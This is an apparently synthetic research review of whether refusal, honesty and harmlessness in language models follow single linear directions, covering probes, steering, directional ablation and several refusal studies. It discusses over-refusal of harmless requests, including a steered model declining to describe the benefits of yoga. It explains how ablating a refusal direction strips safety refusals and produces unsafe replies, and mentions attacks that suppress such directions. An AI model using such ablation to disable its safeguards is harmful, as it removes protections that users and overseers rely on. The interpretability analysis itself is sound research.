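# The limits of single-direction explanations of refusal, honesty and harmlessness in language models

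## What it means to explain a safety behaviour by one direction

Developers train chat assistants to decline dangerous requests (refusal), tell the truth (honesty) and avoid doing harm with what they write (harmlessness). Many researchers have tried to locate these behaviours inside the underlying language models. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A popular proposal is that a behaviour corresponds to a single direction in that space. Points far along a "refusal direction" would then represent requests that the model is about to refuse, and pushing a point along it would make the model refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported such a direction in thirteen open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and much of the later debate starts from that result.

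The proposal is easy to overstate. A direction may be useful for predicting refusals without helping to cause them. Adding it artificially may also cause refusals even though the model ordinarily refuses through a different mechanism. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what researchers measure and what they change.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes token number 1777. A table inside the model converts that number into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms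 the result. Both add their output to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

Because every layer adds to the same sum, what an early layer adds can stay there for a later layer to use. This makes the residual stream a natural place to look and to intervene. A request has a separate activation for each token at each layer. Arditi and colleagues concentrated on the formatting tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet begun to answer.

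### Measuring refusal, harmlessness and honesty

Refusal is the easiest of the three behaviours to count. Arditi and colleagues gave a reply a refusal score of 1 if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. This method misses refusals in unusual words and counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. So they added a safety score, using a second model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to classify whether the reply contained harmful content. If an intervention reduces a model to gibberish, the model no longer refuses, but its output is still safe. The drop in the refusal score alone would make the intervention look more precise than it was. The same phrase-matching, applied to replies to harmless requests, measures over-refusal, the tendency to refuse requests that are acceptable.

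Honesty is harder to test directly, so experimenters usually measure something related. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, wrote yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They then recorded the activations as the model processed each possible answer. A direction found this way separates factual answers from non-factual ones. But in the everyday sense, a speaker is honest when it asserts what it takes to be true, so a model that has the facts wrong can state a falsehood without being dishonest. "Truth direction" and "honesty direction" may therefore refer to different things, even where authors use the terms interchangeably.

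### Finding a direction, reading it and changing it

The most common way to find a direction is the difference in means. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (5, 2) and (3, 0), and two harmless ones produce (2, 2) and (0, 0). The harmful average is (4, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 0), and scaling that to length one gives the direction r = (1, 0).

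The direction r reflects whatever differs on average between the two sets. If the harmful requests were also longer, r would point partly towards length. Chat models also refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the contrast alone cannot separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. It classifies the concept as present when w · h + b is above zero, where h is the activation, w holds the weights, w · h is the weighted sum and b sets the threshold. Researchers usually learn w and b from labelled examples. Lampinen and colleagues fitted theirs by logistic regression on 90% of their questions and tested them on the other 10%. A difference in means can also serve as the weights. In the toy model, r gives the harmful requests scores of 5 and 3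 and the harmless ones 2 and 0, so a threshold of 2.5 classifies all four correctly.

Papers often report a probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. Here it is 1. If one of the harmless requests had scored 4 instead of 2, it would have outscored one of the harmful requests. Three of the four harmful-harmless pairs would then have been ranked correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks examples backwards. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a detector with an AUROC of 1 can still flag every request if its threshold is too low for the data it is used on.

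Reading leaves the model alone. Steering changes it, by adding a multiple α of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αr

Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h · r)r

If h = (3, 1) and r = (1, 0), then h · r is 3, so ablation subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 1), and neither operation changes the second number.

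Ablation differs from steering with a negative coefficient, even though the two can have the same effect on a single activation. Steering with α = −3 would also have turned (3, 1) into (0, 1), but it sends (1, 1) to (−2, 1), while ablation sends (1, 1) to (0, 1). Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so a probe along r ranks them exactly as before. Ablation sets every activation's component along r to zero, so the same probe performs at chance. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at only one layer but removed its direction at every layer, so that no later layer could add it back.

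### Why researchers hoped for straight lines

The idea that models encode concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it predates chat assistants. In word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, researchers noticed in 2013 that taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, extended the idea to neural networks in general and called linear representations the "natural format" for them. They reasoned that most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums. If a feature, meaning some property of the input, lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step, whereas a more complicated encoding would need extra layers. Braun mentions that repeated rescaling of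 activations in transformers also favours directions, because information stored in a vector's direction survives rescaling better than information stored in its length.

A space with a few thousand dimensions has only a few thousand perpendicular directions, which raised the worry that a network would have too few directions for all its features. Elhage and colleagues answered with superposition, in which a network stores many more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. The features interfere with each other somewhat, but the scheme works provided that few are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if every feature must be readable by a linear probe.

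The practical appeal was at least as strong. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) wrote in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that interpreting and controlling a model would become a matter of linear algebra. A monitor for harmful requests would need to compute only one weighted sum per token, and developers could change a behaviour without retraining the model.

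Even the founding examples, word analogies, were less consistent than their fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75% of analogies on an early test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

### Five claims behind one sentence

"The model represents refusal linearly" can mean at least five things, and a different kind of experiment bears on each.

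| Claim | Experiment that tests it | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read refusal from the activations | Fit a linear probe on labelled requests and score it on new ones | Whether the model uses what the probe picks up |
| Adding the direction causes refusal | Steer on harmless requests and count refusals | Whether refusals ordinarily arise this way |
| Removing the direction stops refusal | Ablate on harmful requests and count refusals, checking that the replies still make sense | Whether refusal also needs something else |
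| Only one direction does this | Search for other directions with the same effects | Whether a better search would find one |
| The direction means the same in every context | Keep the direction fixed and repeat the tests in other languages, on other topics and later in a conversation | Contexts that nobody has tried |

Experimenters have most discussed the gap between the probe and everything below it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, meaning that the feature can be linearly decoded, from its use, meaning that later layers rely on it to produce the output. A probe tests only formation, so it can detect a harmful request in an activation even when no later layer uses that information.

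Adding a direction and removing it also test different things. If later layers produce a refusal whenever either of two numbers in the activation is large, raising the first number causes a refusal, but erasing it does nothing for requests that trigger the second. If later layers instead require both numbers to be large, erasing either one stops every refusal, but raising one has no effect while the other stays low. In this second case, two separate directions would each pass the ablation test, so a researcher who found only one could wrongly conclude that refusal has a single direction. Success at both adding and removing is better evidence than success at one, but it doesn't establish that the direction is the only one.

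Steering experiments also need a control, because a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model. Comparing the result with that of a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect is specific to the chosen direction. Park and colleagues define intervention more strictly, requiring the added vector to change its target concept without changing concepts that can vary independently of it. Real directions often fail to meet this requirement. For example, Braun cites work in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A direction can pass all five tests in the table and still have side effects of this kind.

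### What else could be there instead of one direction

A behaviour might involve several directions that together span a plane, or a flat subspace of higher dimension, within the activations. The clearest known example is unrelated to safety. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Projecting the circle onto any single line puts days from opposite sides near the same spot, so a probe along that line confuses them. To read or ablate such a feature, one has to use the whole plane.

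Two directions can both matter without forming a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test, since they could be two separate one-dimensional features. Similarly, two directions that affect refusal might be two aspects of one thing, or they might be a signal for harm and a separate signal for declining. Researchers call a set of directions a concept cone if each direction, and every mixture of them with non-negative weights, affects the same behaviour.

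In a **curved or conditional structure**, the information is present but no flat boundary isolates it. For example, if activations again consist of two numbers, a model might refuse requests at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and answer those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But the rule "refuse when the two numbers have the same sign" classifies all four correctly. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. Lee and colleagues describe an "onion" representation in a recurrent network, an older type of language model, which stored a token's position in concentric shells. Moving outwards along a line in such a structure changes which position the vector encodes, whereas in a linear representation it would only strengthen the same signal.

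A single direction may explain a behaviour at any one point in a conversation, but the direction that works can change with context. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a probe for factual answers with no conversation in progress, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. Along the original direction, false answers now scored as factual and true ones as non-factual. The probe might simply have been tracking whichever answer the model was supposed to give, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples included. The refitted direction still worked for general facts, but during a role-played conversation about the model's own consciousness, it also reversed on questions about that subject.

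Fitting a new linear probe within the new context can help distinguish a direction that has moved from a curved structure, which no linear probe fits even locally. But the same activations can count as a changing direction in one study and as a conditional structure in another, depending on how the data are grouped. In the four-point example, if the second number records whether opposite day is in force, the first number alone separates the points perfectly within either context, but no linear probe can separate them when the contexts are pooled.

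### One name for incompatible hypotheses

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. These papers used the phrase to mean different things. The strong version holds that models represent all features as directions, so a single exception refutes it. The weak version holds that models represent some features this way, which is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a failed case isn't one of those features. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) starts from a linear subspace hypothesis, under which all the information about a concept lies in one linear subspace. This is a much stronger claim than that the concept can be read from a direction, because it rules out a second copy of the information elsewhere in the activation.

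Other versions describe the whole activation rather than a single concept. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) treats each activation as a fixed matrix multiplied by a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses a similar formula that adds concept vectors. Neither formula guarantees that a behaviour like refusal is one of the terms in the sum.

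The circle of weekdays refutes one version of the hypothesis but is compatible with another. Engels and colleagues took the hypothesis to include the claim that features are one-dimensional, which makes the circle a counterexample. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated two ideas. He now preferred to call a representation linear if features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, however many dimensions they have, and a circle can satisfy that definition.

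Reading and steering can also require different vectors, even in a fully linear model. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). The probe that reads "cat" without interference has weights (1, −1), and the one for "happy" has weights (0, 1). A text with both features at strength 1 has the activation (2, 1), and both probes correctly return 1. Steering with (1, 0) moves the activation to (3, 1), which raises "cat" to 2 and leaves "happy" at 1. Steering with the "cat" probe's weights moves it to (3, 0) instead, which raises "cat" to 3 and reduces "happy" to 0. Using an excellent probe as a steering vector may therefore cause side effects that don't come from any non-linearity in the model.

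Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that people confuse probe weights with steering vectors because both are stored as lists of the same length. But the two change in different ways when the coordinates change. If the first coordinate is stretched tenfold, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while a probe (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to keep returning the same scores. The two vectors, which were identical, are now almost 80 degrees apart. Park and colleagues had already shown that such a change at a model's last layer leaves every next-word probability the same if the output vectors are adjusted to compensate. The angle between a probe and a steering vector, which papers routinely report as evidence that the two agree, therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

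Park and colleagues proposed a repair that redefines lengths and angles so that concepts which can vary independently become perpendicular. They prove that reading, steering and the earlier word-pair differences then give the same direction. Lee and colleagues object that the proof covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. One study they cite, whose behaviours included refusal and truthfulness, got its best results at layer 15 of 28.

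Yao and colleagues find the same problem in the best-known refusal experiment. Arditi and colleagues computed one difference in means, then added it at its full length to cause refusals and scaled it to length one before ablating it. The vector's length matters when it is added, but only the line it lies on matters when it is ablated. Both operations are legitimate, and Yao and colleagues accept that both worked, but they object that "a single direction" is a stronger conclusion than either supports. It seems fair to treat the two results as separate evidence, one for the claim about adding the vector and the other for the claim about removing it, and to ask for further evidence that the direction is unique.

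Lee and colleagues want every author to name the model, layer, feature and data, and to state whether the claim concerns formation or use. One of their examples shows that the choice of feature alone can change the result. Researchers trained a small network on records of the board game Othello, then used linear probes to classify each piece. The probes were 99% accurate at telling whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, but only 62 to 75% accurate at telling whether it was black or white. The lower result, which came first, had looked like evidence that the network did not represent the board linearly.

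## Adding and removing refusal directions across kinds of refusal

The case for a single refusal direction was first based on harmful requests. Chat models also decline for other reasons, such as when a question rests on a false premise, requires something the model can't do, or lacks information needed to answer it. Since 2024, researchers have repeated the experiments of adding and removing directions on several of these other kinds of refusal, and their results only partly agree.

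### The original experiment

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each model, they computed a difference in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, separately at each layer and each formatting token after the instruction, which gave them many candidate vectors. They tried the candidates on 32 more instructions of each type and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

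The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. Ablating the chosen direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues called their work "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to extract a direction, and warned that their findings might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger". Ablating the direction slightly lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so it affected more than refusals.

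The final vector was selected from many differences in means because it performed best on behavioural tests, so its success is weak evidence of how well a typical one would perform. This matters when other researchers compute a direction from a different set of prompts and find that ablating it does almost nothing.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether refusals made for different reasons all depend on the same direction. They assembled 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Several sets concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others contain requests that a text model cannot carry out, requests that treat it as a person ("Why did you hit me?"), or questions that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. One set comes from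 XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. They tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

For each set, they took 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones, and computed a difference in means. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They say values on Gemma are typically 0.4 to 0.6. Of the 55 pairs in their table, 18 are in that range, 26 are above it and 11 are below. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes are nearly the same, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for XSTest are almost perpendicular, at −0.06.

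Sampling noise cannot explain the spread. When Joad and colleagues drew fresh sets of 32 prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with one another. The categories fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that are impossible or badly specified.

They then added each direction to the models and ran them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The unmodified model had refused exactly 50 of each. In 31 of the 33 combinations of direction and model, refusal rose to at least 88% on harmful prompts and at least 85% on harmless ones. Both exceptions involved the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen.

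The accuracy figures do not show this change. Before steering, a model correctly refused 50 of 100 harmful prompts and correctly answered 50 of 100 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 50%. If steering makes it refuse everything, it is right on all 100 harmful prompts and wrong on all 100 harmless ones, so its accuracy is still 50%.

Steering strong enough to make a model refuse everything also makes it hard to detect differences between the directions, so weaker steering is more informative. At a strength of 60 on Gemma, the direction for help with crimes produced 100% refusal and 100% over-refusal, whereas the one for incomplete requests produced 94% refusal and only 47% over-refusal. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the directions' effects differ at moderate strength and become nearly identical only at high strength.

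Even so, many of the directions seem to produce much the same over-refusal at a given level of refusal, though at different steering strengths. The crime direction reached 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal at a strength of 30, while the direction for requests that treat the model as a person reached 100% and 66% at a strength of 60. This supports the description of steering as a single control knob. The results at the lowest strengths are harder to trust, because over-refusal there is between 20% and 29%, far below the unsteered rate, which is 50% by the test set's design. Either weak steering made Gemma answer many harmless prompts that it had been refusing, or the table's results come from different prompts.

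The reasons the models gave for refusing did vary. On Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person always produced refusals based on the model's limitations, such as lacking a body, while the general safety direction always produced refusals that mentioned harm or ethics. The effect was less clear on other models, and on Qwen the "person" direction mostly produced safety refusals.

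To test whether these directions only tracked topics, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts behind some of them to keep the subject but change the likely reason for refusing. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's capabilities raised the number of capability-based refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewritings had no effect, and the remaining three changed only four to seven responses each. The directions therefore probably track more than topic, but the evidence is weak that they mainly encode reasons for refusing.

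### A shared core, or a shared target?

To investigate why such different directions all cause refusal, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large set, each with its own direction. The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer. For each kind of refusal, the researchers ranked features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered.

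A steering vector made by averaging the directions of the top ten features again raised refusal and over-refusal together. When each ranking was extended to 1,000 features, between 878 and 893 of them, depending on the layer, appeared in the lists for all 11 categories. The rest were more specialised, responding, for example, to requests to transcribe audio or make exact predictions of the future. On this account, every refusal direction is a different mixture of shared features and specialised ones. Adding any of these directions strengthens the shared features, which makes the model refuse, while the specialised features affect how it phrases the refusal.

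The account is plausible, but the overlap figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A sparse autoencoder activates few features on any one token, so a list of 1,000 features may include many whose activity barely differs between the two sets of prompts. Ties among these could put the same features in every list. Most of the categories also shared a pool of harmless prompts, which would make their rankings more similar. The labels are also unstable. GPT-4 described one feature as concerning "public-harm communications" on the combined data but unsupported media formats on another dataset.

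Simple geometry could produce the same steering results without a large shared core. Suppose that only one unit direction, s, drives refusal, and a researcher finds a different unit direction, r, whose cosine with s is 0.5. Adding 2r moves the activation by 2 × 0.5 = 1 along s, which is as far as adding s itself would move it, but also moves it in directions unrelated to s. Any direction that overlaps with s would therefore steer refusal if the researcher added a large enough multiple of it.

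Ablation has no strength setting that can be increased to compensate in this way. If the activation is s itself, ablating r leaves s − 0.5r, whose component along s is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so three-quarters of the signal remains. Eleven successful additions are therefore compatible with one underlying direction, but the ablation results should depend much more on which direction the researcher has found.

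### Conflicting results from ablation

Joad and colleagues' ablation results appear to contradict each other. In the text, they report that ablating "the safety-derived direction" suppressed safety refusals but left about 30 to 50% of refusals to impossible or badly specified requests. In their main table, which uses one pool of prompts for every direction, ablating the general safety direction turned only 12.5% of refusals into answers on Qwen, 14.1% on Llama and 1.8% on Gemma. Ablating a direction described as a mixture of all 11 categories turned 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% of refusals into answers on the same models.

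The appendices explain most of the discrepancy. The claim in the text rests on separate tests of each category, with 47 harmful prompts per category. These tests used a direction that the paper identifies only as "a single safety-derived refusal direction". On Gemma, it eliminated all refusals about hate speech and crimes. It is very unlikely to be the general safety direction in the main table, which removed only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals across the safety and content-policy categories. Saying that the general safety direction "transfers poorly" to other kinds of refusal is too generous, since it also removed few refusals of its own kind.

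The row for the mixed direction is mislabelled. Its three numbers match the best result for each model from several different recipes, as the detailed appendix figures show:

| How Joad and colleagues built the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts (one of the 11 categories) | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| 32 curated prompts from the same safety dataset | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
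| Three prompts from each of the 11 categories, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Prompts that drew especially clear refusals, average of five samples | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Same recipe as the row above, best of five samples | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Labelled as mixed in the main table | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The figure for Qwen comes from a direction built from a single dataset. Those for Llama and Gemma come from the best of five samples under a procedure that favoured clear refusals. Directions built from equal numbers of prompts from every category did much worse on average, and their success depended heavily on which prompts the researchers drew. On Qwen, it ranged from 17% to 64% across different samples of 33 prompts.

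This undermines the inference from the main table that refusals share a core which only a varied set of prompts can reveal. The directions in the first two rows both came from WildGuardMix, a dataset of safety prompts, yet one removed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and the other 75.8%. Refusal was organised the same way inside Gemma both times, and only the researchers' estimate of the direction changed. A failed ablation may therefore show only that the estimate was poor, which is presumably why Arditi and colleagues needed to compare how candidate directions affected the model's behaviour before choosing one.

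Joad and colleagues also write that over-refusal "drops toward zero" under ablation. But Gemma had already answered the harmless prompts in those tests, so its over-refusal was zero before the intervention.

The better directions removed a larger share of safety and content-policy refusals than of other refusals. On Gemma, the clear-refusal recipe removed an average of 96% of refusals in the first group and 35% in the second. One direction can account for nearly all of Gemma's safety refusals, but many of its refusals of impossible or unclear requests seem to depend on something else. The gap was smaller on Qwen, where the curated direction removed 92% and 76%, and on Llama, where the figures were 73% and 52%. The Llama test was less clean because it used prompts that Qwen had refused.

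### How many dimensions does refusal need?

If one direction isn't enough, a researcher can add or ablate several at once. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions needed to reliably induce and suppress it.

Let S_add(k) be the share of prompts on which adding a combination of k directions causes the behaviour, and S_abl(k) the share on which ablating all k directions stops it. An incoherent reply counts as a failure for both scores. The steering dimensionality is t if neither score falls as k increases up to t, and both stay roughly level beyond it. For example, if ablating one, two, three and five directions stopped 40%, 70%, 90% and 91% of refusals, and addition followed the same pattern, the dimensionality would be three. A score that stays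 near zero is also level, so the size of the scores matters as well as where they level off.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals of harmful requests, a single direction was enough on both models. Adding it had nearly the maximum effect, and ablating it suppressed refusal. Different ways of extracting the direction gave comparable control, so the successful direction was not unique. However, one method, principal component analysis, worked on Qwen but not on Llama, possibly because it first subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which a difference in means relies on.

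They also studied what they call refusal in general contexts by giving the models harmless questions, such as one about nuclear fission and fusion, with an instruction to refuse every request. Intervening on five dimensions did not control this behaviour. Ablation had little effect on Llama. On Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent.

One working direction is enough to show that one dimension suffices for safety refusals, but the failure of five dimensions on general refusals does not show that general refusal has six or more. That failure could reflect the method for choosing the dimensions, which differed between the two cases. For safety refusals, Wang and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless requests before the model had answered. For general refusals, they attached a finished refusal or a finished answer to the same question and compared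 activations at the end of the text. The model's state after a finished refusal may differ from its state when it is about to write one.

They also ablated directions only in the middle third of the layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated them at every layer. This narrower ablation still worked on safety refusals, but later layers could still have restored a signal for general refusals. A more basic problem is that a model told to decline is following an instruction when it declines, so an intervention must make it stop following that instruction, which may have little to do with refusal.

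One of their comparisons avoids the difference in extraction. They instructed the models to refuse everything, then ablated the directions that had suppressed refusals of harmful requests. The models mostly kept refusing. This is better evidence that the two kinds of refusal depend on different things, and it is consistent with the refusals of impossible requests that survived ablation on Gemma.

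### Declining for lack of knowledge

A model can also decline because it has no reliable answer. Researchers call this abstention or knowledge-based refusal, and its wording may closely resemble that of a safety refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using more closely matched prompts than earlier studies had. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts. In each group, one prompt asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, another makes a similar request that raises a safety or privacy problem, and the other two are harmless, answerable counterparts to these. A template such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" can produce either kind of refusal, depending on the target.

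They kept only groups on which all six of their models behaved as intended. Three were standard chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the other three were copies trained further in both kinds of refusal. For each model, they computed one direction from the knowledge prompts and their controls, and another from the safety prompts and their controls. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

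Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a part specific to its type. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39, out of a total length of 1. These lengths follow from the cosine between the two directions, so they are not further evidence of a large common component. If two unit vectors have cosine c, each has a length of √((1 + c)/2) along the line midway between them. That length is 0.92 for c = 0.70, and even two perpendicular directions would each have a "shared" part of 0.71.

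A linear probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was also 80 to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%. The knowledge probe was the more accurate of the two on its own data, so the gap was not simply due to a worse probe. It may have relied on signs that a name was fictional, which would not help it recognise a privacy violation.

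Because of this, and because the two signals diverge in the last few layers, Son and colleagues propose that models "commit-then-specify", meaning that they first move towards refusal and later determine the grounds. The shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and suppresses words such as "sure", while the difference between the two directions separates words about available information from words about law and privacy. But the order is inferred from where the signals become visible. The asymmetry between the probes was already present in early layers, and nobody blocked the early signal to see whether the later one would disappear.

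Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found their abstention direction without using harmful prompts. They computed separate directions for questions whose answer is missing from a given text, mathematical problems with no solution, and questions with false premises. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. The line that best fitted all three captured 55 to 67% of their combined squared length, compared with the 33% expected if the three were perpendicular. They therefore describe it as a dominant shared component of abstention rather than a complete account.

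Adding this shared direction made Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B abstain on 88 to 93% of ordinary trivia questions they had previously answered. The replies differed in form from safety refusals. For example, when asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama with the abstention direction added replied that there was no record of such a person. With the refusal direction added at the same strength, it replied that it couldn't provide information on that.

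Subtracting the abstention direction also reduced safety refusal, although the two directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.68, depending on the model. When Lim and colleagues subtracted it, the models stopped refusing between 72% and 100% of 100 harmful prompts, almost all of which they had refused before. Subtracting a random direction of the same length had little effect. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Muhammad Aaliyan, which found that abstention and safety refusal do not share a dominant direction. Their result is compatible with that finding because two distinct directions can both affect refusal.

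*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) added ambiguous questions to the comparison. Its pairs of prompts share a template and differ only in the part that gives the model a reason to abstain. On Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19, but steering along one often changed how the model responded to the other kinds of prompt. For example, subtracting the harm direction led the model to invent an actress for a film character that it had previously failed to recognise. The effects were asymmetrical. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on questions about fictional things but barely affected refusal of harmful requests.

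Estimates of the overlap between knowledge-based and safety-based refusal thus run from 0.19 to 0.79, but they aren't directly comparable. Son and colleagues matched their knowledge and safety prompts by topic and reported the figure from the layer where the two directions agreed most. Itai and colleagues matched each prompt to a control but didn't match prompts across kinds of refusal, and they compared the most effective direction for each kind, even when those directions came from different layers. They also found that directions from matched templates had larger effects than directions from unrelated datasets, although their evaluation prompts came from the same templates, which favoured the matched directions. The choice of prompts seems to affect the results as much as the choice of model, as in Joad and colleagues' ablations.

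### Recognising harm and declining

Because models refuse most harmful requests, the original direction may reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models represent the two separately. They note that researchers had often assumed the refusal direction also represented harmfulness, and had used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

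Zhao and colleagues draw their main evidence from steering. They report that moving activations along a harmfulness direction can make a model classify harmless instructions as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's classification. They also found that, without steering, a model sometimes refused instructions it had internally classified as harmless. On this view, over-refusal does not always result from misclassifying a safe request as dangerous.

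Joad and colleagues have data that bear on whether the usual refusal direction is purely about refusal, although they present them mainly as a check on stability. They sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether Gemma refused them. The usual direction comes from comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. They also compared harmless prompts that it refused with harmless ones that it answered, which varies refusal but keeps harmfulness roughly constant. If the usual direction were purely about refusal, the two comparisons should give similar directions, but the average cosine similarity between them was about 0.10.

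This suggests that a large part of the usual "refusal direction" on Gemma reflects harmfulness or something that accompanies it. The conclusion is tentative, because harmless prompts that a model refuses are unusual and often look dangerous. The direction computed from them was also less stable, with an agreement of 0.77 between two samples, compared with 0.92 for the usual direction. On XSTest prompts, its cosine with the usual direction was higher, at 0.39, but still well below both of those figures.

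The distinction also suggests two explanations for Gemma 7B's refusal to discuss yoga. Adding Arditi and colleagues' vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal, which the model then explained in the usual way. We can't tell which from the reply alone. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions. The method is based on the idea that attacks succeed by suppressing these directions before the model starts to reply.

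### What survives of the single direction

The claim that one direction can control refusal has held up for the requests on which Arditi and colleagues tested it. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effects of adding and ablating the direction on newer models, and the best directions in Joad and colleagues' appendices removed most safety refusals on all three of their models. The direction has to be well chosen, though, because others that look equally reasonable, computed from the same dataset with the same formula, can fail almost completely.

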